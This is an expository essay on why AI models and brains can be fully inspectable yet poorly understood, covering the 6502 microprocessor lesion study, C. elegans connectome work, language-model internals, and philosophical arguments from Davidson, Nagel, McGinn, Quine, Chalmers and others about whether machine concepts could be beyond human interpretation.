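# Why non-human thinking can be interpretable in principle and still not be understood in practice

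## Full access to a system and the understanding of it

Interpretability is the study of how a system that processes information arrives at its results. In artificial intelligence the system is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set by an automatic training procedure rather than from rules written by a programmer. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brains, and biologists with the calls of whales and other animals. The *interpreter* is the person, research group or, more recently, AI model that tries to understand the system.

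A system is *interpretable in principle* if there is a true account of it that an interpreter with enough time, memory and teaching could follow. Actual interpreters can still fail to understand such a system, even when they can inspect every part of it, as an experiment on a 1970s computer chip showed.

### The microprocessor experiment

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the belief, common among neuroscientists, that they mainly lack data and that bigger recordings and better algorithms will bring insight. Nobody can check this on a brain, because nobody knows the correct explanation of how a brain works. So Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, which engineers already understand.

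The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, with a near-identical version in the Atari VCS game console. A group called Visual6502 had already stripped the casing off several chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring. This gave a list of 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, and all the connections between them. The equivalent map of a nervous system is called a connectome. A simulation built from the list yields the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. In several respects the chip ought to be easier to understand than a brain. It has one type of transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also contains no randomness, and an experimenter can change anything in it.

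The video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall stood in for three behaviours of the animal. The simulator ran too slowly for anyone to play them, so Jonas and Kording recorded ten seconds of each game starting up.

Jonas and Kording began with the oldest method, which is to damage part of an animal's brain and see what the animal can no longer do. They forced each transistor's input high in turn, so that it stayed on, and checked whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of each of three games. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped exactly one. These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip. The transistors carry out small operations such as adding binary digits, and a given game happens to need some of them while it starts. Someone who had only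 these results might mistake a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong for one specific to that game. Jonas and Kording called such a finding "grossly misleading" and doubted that it would carry over to a fourth game.

Most of the other methods are harder to dismiss because they picked up something real. One algorithm sorts transistors by their pattern of connections. When run on the part of the chip that holds three of its registers (small stores for a single number), it separated the transistors that retain a state from those that mostly invert a signal. Jonas and Kording also counted each switch from off to on as a "spike", like the firing of a neuron, and plotted the rate of spikes against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, much as cells in the visual system are, but none of the five examples they showed is directly involved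 in setting the pixel's brightness. Average activity over whole regions of the chip had rhythms quite similar to those in brain recordings, but these were by-products too.

Granger causality is a statistical test of whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another. It correctly showed the registers influencing the accumulator, where the results of arithmetic collect, but for Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction. Lastly, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six followed the chip's clock, and one followed the line that switches between reading memory and writing to it.

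A student of computer engineering learns a different description of the same chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction switches on particular modules, such as the arithmetic unit and two registers. The result goes into a register or back to memory, and the cycle starts again. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. None of the analyses led to that description, although a reader who already has it can see why most of them came out as they did. Jonas and Kording thought that theory would have helped most obviously, because if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. They still considered the wiring diagram useful, since they could not have built the simulation without it, and they warned against applying conclusions about chips directly to brains.

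The replies disputed the test more than the result. SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), a blogger's response, fairly objects that the 6502 is a general computing machine, so a study that damages it should look for lost computing functions, not lost games. The same post adds that limited understanding can still be useful. Jonas and Kording had already partly conceded the first point. They wrote that the damage would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, but that neuroscientists can seldom make an animal do that. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* questions the standard of success. Engineers are satisfied with a hierarchy of modules because they built one, but nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

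In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a very small neural network, with twelve inputs and six possible actions, that played Space Invaders passably. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. They then damaged the network one part at a time. Removing neuron 0 and all eleven of its connections hardly changed the score, but cutting just one of those connections, a loop from neuron 0 back to itself, did more harm than cutting any other connection in the network. The individual lesions therefore gave conflicting evidence about how much neuron 0 mattered to the network's play.

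So Fakhar and Hilgetag damaged parts in combination and computed what game theorists call the Shapley value. Let v(S) be the network's score when only the parts in S are working. Put all the parts in a random order, let S be those that come before part i, and take the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The average of this difference over many orders is the value of part i. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most influential. The critics of the chip experiment are therefore partly right, since a better method does find what a worse one misses. But a network of N parts has 2^N combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to use a sample of 1,000 orders, and a ranking by influence doesn't show what the influential parts do. To find that out, they had to examine the mechanism itself, which centred on two neurons that inhibit themselves and each other.

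*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the 6502 study lacked a theory, a prior idea of which structures do which jobs. It also points to the problem of scale. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 175 billion adjustable numbers, roughly 50 million for every transistor in the 6502. The comparison is loose, since an adjustable number is not a switch, but it gives a sense of how much work it would take to test the parts one by one.

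### The worm's wiring diagram

Jonas and Kording remarked that their chip is closer in scale and specialisation to the worm *C. elegans* than to a mouse. The worm has 302 neurons, and in 1986 biologists published a map of the synapses, or points of contact, between them. Many scientists hailed the map as a blueprint for how signals flow through the brain, but models built on it bore little resemblance to the activity of living worms, according to The Transmitter's 2025 news report *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. Emmons (2024) reported in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many of the neurons were still unknown.

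Part of the trouble was that nobody had measured the signals systematically. Randi and colleagues did so in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022). They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and imaged how the others responded, covering 23,427 pairs. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, but activating a neuron often set off others to which it had no direct connection.

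*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compares the two maps over the same 188 head neurons. The wiring map has 3,250 links and the signalling map has 1,151. The same clustering method divided the wiring into 20 groups of neurons and the signalling into six. The similarity between the two groupings was 0.105, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means agreement by chance. Only the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, formed its own group in both, probably because just two synaptic connections join it to the rest of the network. The best-connected neurons also differ, with only one pair, involved in crawling backwards, in that set on both maps.

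Signals can pass along chains of neurons, which makes the groups harder to tell apart. Some connections do nothing because the receiving cell lacks the right receptor. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small molecules that drift to cells the neurons don't touch. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, a draft map of this "wireless" signalling, shows a dense network that the synaptic diagram leaves out.

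The wiring does help predict neural activity. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024), Creamer, Leifer and Pillow fitted a fairly simple mathematical model to the recordings, allowing connections only where the worm has synapses. They then simulated the activation of single neurons and compared the results with held-back data from other worms. Responses vary from worm to worm, and the model's predictions matched the worms' responses 92% as well as those responses matched each other. The model got many pairs of unconnected neurons right by passing the signal through neurons in between. Shuffling the connections made it much worse, and adding connections that the worm lacks did not improve it.

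What a researcher can predict today therefore depends on the data used alongside the map. The map alone shows some broad features, such as the separateness of the pharynx. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) reviews evidence that it also shows much of how the circuits for movement are organised, but describes the exact relation between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved. Recordings add much more. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a network of about 15 neurons, driven by more than 100 others and tuned to whole-brain imaging, that reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and reversing. Neither the map nor the models yet explain how effective connections shift with context, or why the same neuron draws different responses in genetically identical worms.

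The fruit fly, whose wiring is now also known down to single synapses, allows a stricter test. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a simulation that uses this wiring as found, with nothing fitted. The simulation reproduces some known biology, and a pathway conducts if it supplies roughly 2% or more of its target's input. The failures trace back to an electrical synapse and ongoing background activity, which the wiring diagram doesn't include.

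### Access, explanation and practical understanding

An interpreter has *access* to a system when it can read every part of it. An *explanation* exists if there is a true account of how the system works, even if nobody has found it. An interpreter has *practical understanding* when it can use an account to predict what the system will do, change the system on purpose and answer new questions about it. Unlike the truth of an account, practical understanding depends on the interpreter, and it comes in degrees.

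Access to the 6502 was complete, and the explanation of how it works was in textbooks. Engineers understood the chip in practice, but a neuroscientist using only the standard methods would not have. The worm is a less clear case because access is incomplete. The map shows the synapses but not the strength of each one, or what the peptides are doing at a given moment. The model predicts the worm's activity well but has not made the worm much clearer to people, a point that Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, made to The Transmitter. The model is evidence that the wiring causes the activity, but a person cannot yet tell from it where the causality lies. Buelow suggested testing a well-studied part, such as the sensory system, to find out.

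Prediction can also succeed for the wrong reasons. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) connects a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly body through an artificial neural network, trained to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The creature walks very much like a fly, but it is biologically meaningless, as the paper stresses, and teaches nothing about either animal. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes a corresponding distinction for AI models. An explanation may produce the same outputs as the model it explains and still be wrong about how the model produces them. The paper calls an explanation faithful in the fuller sense only if its intermediate steps match the model's own, layer by layer.

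Calling a system interpretable "in principle" sets aside the interpreter's limits of time, memory, money and teaching, but the interpreter still needs an explanation of what the system does. Someone working through GPT-3's arithmetic with pencil and paper, at one multiplication per second, would need about 5,500 years to produce a single word of output. Even if we ignore that limit, they would finish knowing which word came out and have no better idea why. To understand the model, they would need something shorter than the calculation that still let them predict what the model will do next time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly connect understanding with compression, though they note that turning a file into a zip file does not help anyone understand it. The compressed version has to be in terms that the interpreter can use. Some of these terms can be taught. The word "adder" means nothing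 to a person who has never met binary arithmetic, but a short course would be enough to explain it. Whether AI models have any concepts that no course could teach is disputed.

### What there is to read in an AI model

A language model first splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of *layers* then transforms these lists one layer at a time, and after the last layer the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The *weights* are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms the lists. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The *activations* are the lists of numbers that the model computes along the way, and they differ from one input to the next.

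In most current language models, each layer adds to the list it receives rather than replacing it. If x is the list for some token before a layer, and f(x) is what the layer computes, then the next layer receives x + f(x). Part of f also draws on the lists of earlier tokens, which is how earlier words in a sentence affect later ones. Researchers call this running list the *residual stream*. Because layers add to it rather than replace it, a much later layer can still use a result from an early one.

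A list x of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and many of the things researchers look for are directions in that space. A *feature* is a property of the input or the situation that the model represents and uses, such as the text being in French. If a direction v of length one stands for French, then the product x · v measures how strongly that feature is present in x. A feature seldom corresponds to a single number in the list, partly because models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken features to subatomic particles because researchers cannot see them directly and have to propose them before finding them.

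Researchers check such a proposal with an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the model's internal state made to see its effect on the output. For example, they might replace x with x + 5v partway through an English text and see whether the model continues in French. Forcing a transistor on was also an intervention, but a cruder one, because it could target only a component and not a property like French.

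Anyone who holds the weights can do all of this as often as they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find this odd enough to call interpretability "the strange science". A neural network is a mathematical object, yet researchers study it much as naturalists study an unfamiliar organism, by watching it and experimenting on it. They can observe it exactly, repeat every experiment perfectly, and intervene at any point, to any precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who can see and move every atom in the universe. A biologist puzzled by the worm can always suspect an unmeasured peptide or a difference between one animal and the next. Nothing in an AI model is hidden in this way, so missing data cannot be the reason why people understand these models so poorly. The 6502 was just as open to inspection, but a small team of engineers designed it and could say what each part was for. The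 computations inside a neural network came from training and nobody designed them, so no engineer has a description of them to offer.

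## Arguments about whether some thought is beyond interpretation in principle

Even with complete access to an AI model, there may be no account of it that people could follow. Philosophers have long argued over whether some thoughts are beyond human understanding, usually using untranslatable languages, bats and Martians as examples. In 2026, two papers addressed the question for language models with more formal arguments. If an argument that some thoughts are beyond understanding succeeded, interpretability would have a limit that more money or ingenuity could not overcome.

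### Davidson on untranslatable languages

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea that two groups of thinkers could have wholly different conceptual schemes, or systems of categories for making sense of the world. He began from the premise that speakers share a scheme if someone can translate their languages into each other. Thinkers with a wholly different scheme would then have a language we could not translate any significant part of. Davidson asked what could show that it was a language at all, since any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity seems equally to be evidence that the activity is not speech. He believed that an activity we cannot interpret is not speech, but he thought this needed an argument, since otherwise it merely stipulates that a language is whatever we can translate.

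An intermediary doesn't help show that some thought is beyond interpretation. Suppose we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. We would know this only because a Saturnian seemed to tell us that he was translating Plutonian, and we should then wonder whether we had understood him.

Defenders of alien schemes therefore need some other test of what counts as a language. Davidson found two candidates in their writings: that a language organises the world (or experience), and that it fits it. To organise something is to arrange the things in it. An order to tidy a closet without moving the shirts and shoes inside makes no sense. So a language that organises the world must pick out things in it, and if they are the same things that we pick out, a translator can start from those. As for fitting, a theory that fits all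 possible evidence, past and future, is just a true theory. An alien scheme would then be a set of largely true sentences that we cannot translate.

Davidson's last step was to deny that we understand truth apart from translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence s of that language, a statement of the form

s is true if and only if p

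where p translates s into the language of the theory. "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation there is nothing to put in the place of p.

Davidson had a separate argument about partial failures of translation. An interpreter needs to know what a speaker believes in order to work out what she means, and needs to know what she means in order to work out what she believes. The interpreter can only start by assuming that she is right about most things, a policy known as the principle of charity. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl" (both are two-masted boats). If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently from us and has made no mistake about the boat. We can always explain a difference like this by adjusting what we take someone to believe or what we take him to mean, so no evidence forces us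 to attribute it to concepts rather than opinions. Davidson concluded that we could never have grounds for saying that other people's concepts or beliefs differ radically from ours. He also declined to say that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, because he thought that claim equally empty.

Davidson's argument does not rule out a language model with thousands of familiar concepts and a few that nobody can translate. He accepted that one language can have words with no match in another, and that we can make sense of such gaps when they are local and we can translate the language around them.

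Davidson also took speech as his evidence, but there are other kinds. A chess program that wins is plainly distinguishing good positions from bad ones, whether or not anyone can translate the distinctions it draws. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might find a pattern of activations, measure when it is active and show that altering it changes the model's behaviour, yet be unable to say what it stands for. A follower of Davidson could answer that "stands for something" would then mean little more than "does something". But the researchers would still have evidence of a working distinction before they could translate it, which Davidson's argument about total failure of translation seemed to rule out.

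### Nagel's bat and his reply to Davidson

A more basic objection is that Davidson showed only what we could have reason to say, and more may exist than that. Nagel (1974) gave the best-known argument that more does exist, in *What is it like to be a bat?*

Nagel defines an organism as conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Bats are mammals, and hardly anyone doubts that they have experiences. Most of them perceive the world by sonar, matching their own shrieks to the echoes, and no human sense works like this. Nagel also holds that people can imagine only by drawing on their own experience. Someone who pictures having webbed arms and spending the day upside down in an attic learns what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does. They still can't know what it is like for the bat, except in very general terms such as "pain" or "hunger".

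Nagel argued that there are facts no human language can express. He imagined Martians with minds quite different from ours, who might be unable to form any conception of human experience. They might infer that there is nothing precise it is like to be human, and we know they would be wrong. We would make the same mistake if we denied that a fact exists because we can't conceive of it. Nagel distinguished such facts from those that people merely haven't reached yet, such as facts about transfinite numbers before the mathematician Georg Cantor discovered them.

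Nagel himself thought people might partly overcome this barrier. He noted that some blind people detect objects from the echoes of clicks or cane taps, and that a person who knew what this was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. He also proposed an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing the structure of an experience to beings who cannot have it. It could start with an attempt to explain sight to a person blind from birth. He expected such descriptions to leave something out but to convey far more than people can now.

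Nagel saw no comparable obstacle to learning about a bat's neurophysiology, and he thought intelligent Martians might come to know more about the human brain than people ever will. We could therefore explain how a bat's brain gets from an echo to a turn in flight, and researchers who study AI models mostly want that kind of explanation. Nagel's argument is a problem for them only if they want to know what it is like to be the model, supposing it is like anything.

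In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel turned from experience to reality in general and charged Davidson with idealism, the doctrine that what exists depends on minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates the thesis Nagel was attacking: necessarily, if something exists, then someone who counts as one of us could conceive that it exists. Someone counts as one of us if their mental capacities are not significantly above or below Nagel's own. Nagel's counterexample was a group of people with a permanent mental age of nine. They could never understand the general theory of relativity, but it would still be true even if nobody cleverer had ever lived. A philosopher among them who denied that anything could exist beyond what they can conceive would be mistaken, and Nagel saw no reason to think that our situation is different.

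Davidson's defenders can correctly point out that we could translate these people's language without trouble, so their scheme is not alien. But this doesn't answer the charge. Nagel seems to have the better argument about what may exist. Davidson still has a point about evidence, because anyone who says that a particular system has a thought we cannot understand must support the claim with something we do understand.

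### McGinn on closed minds

McGinn (1989) defined this possibility in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* A type of mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. For example, monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real.

McGinn illustrated the definition with a mind that works as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds work, by copying every idea from a sense impression. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom. It might still notice the events that atoms explain, but it would always be puzzled by them. Human minds are less limited, but they too must work on some principles, and McGinn thought that anyone who claims those principles can solve every problem people can pose would need to argue for it.

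McGinn went beyond the possibility of closure and argued that consciousness is an actual case. In his view, some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces conscious experience, and people could look for that property by introspection or by studying the brain. Through introspection they find conscious states, but not how those states depend on the brain. By studying the brain they find physical properties, and the theories they build to explain those properties only add more of the same kind. He concluded that people are closed to the property that would solve the problem, although there is nothing miraculous about it.

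McGinn's argument depends mostly on the claim about what brain science could ever discover, and such predictions have been wrong before. He noted that John Locke, in the seventeenth century, thought the true science of matter was eternally beyond us, and he conceded that Locke now appears to have been wrong.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn's conclusion does not follow from his evidence. McGinn wanted to show that people cannot produce the true theory of consciousness, a limit Vlerick and Boudry call representational closure. In their view, his evidence is that people find the problem bewildering, which supports at most psychological closure, an inability to grasp the theory intuitively. Either kind of closure can occur without the other. People have understood Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy perfectly well although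 it is false, and scientists might write down a true theory of consciousness that never makes intuitive sense to them. Physicists are arguably in this position with quantum mechanics, which they use to make extremely accurate predictions while disagreeing about what it means.

This is a good reply to McGinn, and it suits the practical standard of understanding, which an interpreter can meet with a theory that never feels natural to her. But a true representation of an AI model is easy to get and isn't enough for understanding. The file of weights represents the model exactly, yet nobody understands the model just by having the file. Vlerick and Boudry also require a representation to be in an intelligible medium, and understanding to consist of a connected web of such representations. The dispute is about whether people could produce such a web for a whole language model.

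### Quine's surplus of translations and Chalmers's thought log

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), raised the opposite difficulty. A linguist arrives among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and a local says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", and these are present whenever a rabbit is. Further questions don't settle it, because the linguist has to translate the words for "same" and "another" as well, and can adjust those to suit any of the choices. Quine concluded that several translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say and do while disagreeing with one another, and that there is no further fact about which manual is right. (Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that if a lion could talk we could not understand it, on the usual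 reading because words take their meaning from a way of life, and we do not share the lion's.)

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, finds Quine's problem in neural networks. His example is an image classifier trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, so it learned to treat snow as the sign of a wolf. He concludes that interpretations of such systems will always be partial. The example is weak because a photograph of a wolf on grass would show whether the classifier was relying on snow, whereas no such test could separate Quine's rival meanings. Quine's rival meanings are also fairly harmless in practice, since a linguist could hold the same conversations with either translation manual. Rival explanations of a neural network can matter more when they imply different results from changing its internal state.

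Quine and Davidson limited the interpreter to evidence from behaviour. The philosopher David Lewis dropped that restriction in 1974. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes the same exercise for AI systems, starting from the network's structure, weights, activations and history. Nobody could have carried out the exercise on Karl, but most of the facts it requires are available for a neural network.

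Chalmers wants interpretability methods to list a system's *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing something, wanting it or thinking it 25% likely. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, since a system may represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. Chalmers calls the ideal tool a *thought log*. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

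Small parts of this exist. Chalmers describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on the board game Othello and then trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to tell which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activations so that the probe read white instead of black on a square, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for the places in a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The last layer before the output mattered most, as one would expect, followed by certain activations in a middle layer. Researchers can edit that middle layer so that the model answers "Rome" and even advises tourists to fly there. But the edit is fragile. When asked to name the tower in Rome, the model does not answer "the Eiffel Tower". Both methods also need a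 researcher to choose the proposition beforehand, so neither would find a thought that nobody had expected.

Chalmers allows for attitudes unlike ours. New kinds designed for AI systems may replace familiar ones such as belief and desire. Their contents need not have the form of sentences. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings counts, because the map can be right or wrong about the world. Even a thermostat qualifies, since it registers one temperature and aims at another. Where no human sentence expresses what a system represents, Chalmers suggests inventing notation to capture it as well as possible, though perhaps imperfectly. He does require that a system which wants something will tend to do what it believes will get it. Without that link, there would be little reason to call its states beliefs and desires.

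Much like Davidson's principle of charity, this requires the interpreter to find the system reasonable to some degree before interpreting it at all. It also shows how someone could read a complete log and still not understand it. If the log used a new symbol for an inexpressible content, readers could learn that the content was there and perhaps what it led to, but not what it meant. Chalmers doesn't claim that a complete log is possible. Someone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a log has to be selective, and there is no finished theory of which physical or computational facts make a state the particular belief it is. He expects the project to take decades.

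### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the hope that people can understand such systems into an explicit conjecture. If C_M is the set of concepts that a machine can use and C_H the set that people can use, then C_M \ C_H contains the machine's concepts that people lack. People could learn some of these with effort and good teaching. *Alien concepts* are those that people could not grasp even then. The Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the claim that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable intelligence. The Weak Principle replaces "everything" with "most". A suitable intelligence is one that contains implicit explanations of the world and falls within "some explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for others to define.

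The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. His model is universality in computing, where any computer past a fairly low threshold can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. If explanation works the same way, people have already passed the threshold and the nine-year-olds in Nagel's example have not. A more powerful mind would think faster and remember more, but people could follow any of its explanations with notes, tools and patience.

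Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they offer no argument that either principle is true, and they invite others to formalise and prove them. The comparison with computing is not enough on its own. The universality of computation already holds between people and language models, because a person could in principle work through GPT-3's arithmetic by hand, but that person might still not understand the model. A proof of explanatory universality would therefore need a definition of explanation that doesn't count working through the arithmetic. It would also have to define the complexity class without mentioning human abilities, because otherwise the principle would mean only that people can understand whatever people can understand.

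The weak principle matters more for research. If it is false, people cannot understand most of what drives an AI model's behaviour, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain models by their internal mechanisms, cannot do what its supporters hope. If only the strong principle is false, some alien concepts exist, and how much they limit interpretability depends on what the model uses them for.

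### Counting the properties of a model

Pierucci and colleagues argue from set theory that human descriptions cover only a small part of what could go on in a model. Let Z be the set of all values that the list of numbers at some point in a network could have. A property of the model's state, such as "the model is representing Paris", is mathematically the subset of Z for which it holds, and every subset of Z is a possible property.

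A description, whether in English, algebra or computer code, is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet. One can list all finite strings in order of length, so there are only countably many descriptions, as many as there are whole numbers. If the activations can be any real numbers, Z is infinite, and an infinite set has more than countably many subsets. Cantor's method shows why. If the properties that have descriptions are listed as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and each is paired with a different state z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, one can define a new property that includes zₙ exactly when Pₙ leaves it out. This property differs from every Pₙ in at least one state, so it was not on the list. Some properties of the idealised model therefore have no finite description.

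Real networks store numbers to a limited precision, which makes Z finite. Each property either includes or excludes each state, so N states give 2^N properties, and three states give eight. Every property now has a description, because one can list the states it includes, but the list may be extremely long. If a layer's state is a list of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, N is 2^65,536, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. A table that records yes or no for every state needs N bits, and few properties have a much shorter description. There are fewer than 2^(N−10) strings of under N − 10 bits, so fewer than one property in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full table.

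The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show which properties a model uses. Almost all of the 2^N possible properties are arbitrary collections of states with nothing in common. An idealised pendulum's position and speed also have uncountably many possible properties, so the count alone doesn't show that a system has indescribable thoughts. Pierucci and colleagues accept much of this. They reserve "representation" for structures that reliably track something and play a part in the computation, and they call it an empirical question whether trained models have any representations that people cannot interpret.

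Every property that a real model uses can be described. Suppose later layers respond to some property of z, for instance by making the model answer "yes" whenever z has it. Then "the states from which these weights produce a yes", followed by the weights, is a finite description of that property. For a model the size of GPT-3, this description would take about 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits per weight, which is a lot to read but far less than a number with 20,000 digits. Any representation that researchers could locate with a repeatable procedure also has a finite description, namely the procedure. So the uninterpretable representations that Pierucci and colleagues hope to find cannot be among the indescribable properties they prove exist.

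Such a representation would be hard to understand because of the gap between a description and an explanation that a person can follow. Counting strings does not measure that gap, since the list of finite descriptions includes both the 2.8 trillion bits and "the text is in French".

### The argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reaches a much stronger conclusion from the history of AI. In the 1980s, companies and laboratories built *expert systems* by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew as rules of the form "if this, then that". The systems worked in some narrow fields but never became a general form of AI. Cheng's argument is a proof by contradiction:

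1. Assume that someone can fully explain a large language model.
2. To explain it fully is to give a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
3. A set of human-readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the set of rules cannot cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the assumption.

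The fourth step is true of the expert systems people built, but the argument needs it to be true of every possible set of rules, however large, and it isn't. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens has 50,000^1,000 possible inputs, or about 10^4,699. Each input could have its own rule of the form "if the input is this, give these probabilities for the next token". Anyone could read any single rule, and together the rules would match the model exactly. No one could store them all, but a far smaller set of rules gives the same results. It consists of the instructions for the model's arithmetic and the model's weights, and a computer follows it every time the model runs.

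Cheng could answer that billions of rules are not human-readable as a set because nobody can read them all. His conclusion would then be that no set of rules short enough for people to read captures everything a language model does. That may well be true, but it is a claim about size. Cheng almost grants this when he discusses Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese parable whose skill defies explanation. He writes that a thick enough manual could cover every case in theory, though not in practice.

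Later in the paper, Cheng denies that size is the obstacle. He argues that discrete rules cannot capture quantities that vary continuously and all depend on each other. The best angle for the butcher's wrist, for example, depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force and angle a moment before. But physicists routinely describe such quantities with discrete rules. The planets all pull on one another continuously, yet Newton's law of gravitation describes these forces in one line, and computers follow the planets in discrete steps as accurately as anyone needs. A language model is an easier case because it already runs in discrete steps on a digital machine. Cheng is also wrong that its billions of parameters all influence one another at once, with no clear causal chain. In the usual design, the weights stay fixed and the layers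 run in order.

Another problem with the second step is that a full explanation need not list what a system will do in every case. Engineers understood the 6502 chip without a table of its responses to every possible program, because they knew what its parts did and could work out a response when they needed it.

Under a theorem from algorithmic information theory that Cheng cites, any explanation significantly simpler than the model it explains must be wrong about some inputs. The theorem does not show that these errors are common, or that they fall on the model's most valuable abilities, as Cheng's title claims. He supports partial explanations and thinks interpretability research should use them to narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

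### What still depends on the interpreter

Even if Davidson was right that we can translate most of what any speaker says, his argument sets no limit on how long the translation will take or how much of the speaker's behaviour the interpreter must see first. Only work on a particular language or model can show how many local gaps in translation remain and whether they contain anything important. If Quine was also right, several translation manuals will work, and the one the interpreter ends up with may depend on the habits of her own language.

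McGinn defines closure relative to the interpreter. A theory closed to people as they are now might be open to people with better instruments or to another AI model, and we would have to study those minds to find out. Nagel's barrier varies even from person to person, since a blind person who navigates by clicking is better placed than a sighted person to begin understanding a bat's experience.

Explanatory Optimism holds that people can reach understanding if they have enough time, good explanations and suitable tools, but it doesn't specify how long this would take or what resources it would require. The strong principle would still be true if nobody understood GPT-3 until the thirtieth century. It is therefore little help to someone who has to decide this year whether a model is safe to use.

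The counting argument leaves open which of the possible properties training has selected, and how far an interpreter can shorten their descriptions without losing what she needs. The theorem about simple explanations leaves her to decide how many errors are too many. An explanation that fails on one input in a hundred is good enough for someone curious about why a model writes better in French than in Welsh, but not for someone who has to certify that the model will never help to build a weapon.

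## Concepts stored in overlapping patterns

Researchers who wanted to interpret neural networks began with single neurons. In a language model, most neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block inside each layer. Each neuron computes a single number from the list of numbers it receives, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. If every neuron stood for one concept, interpreting a model would be long but simple work. Researchers would run a lot of text through the model and record what made each neuron active.

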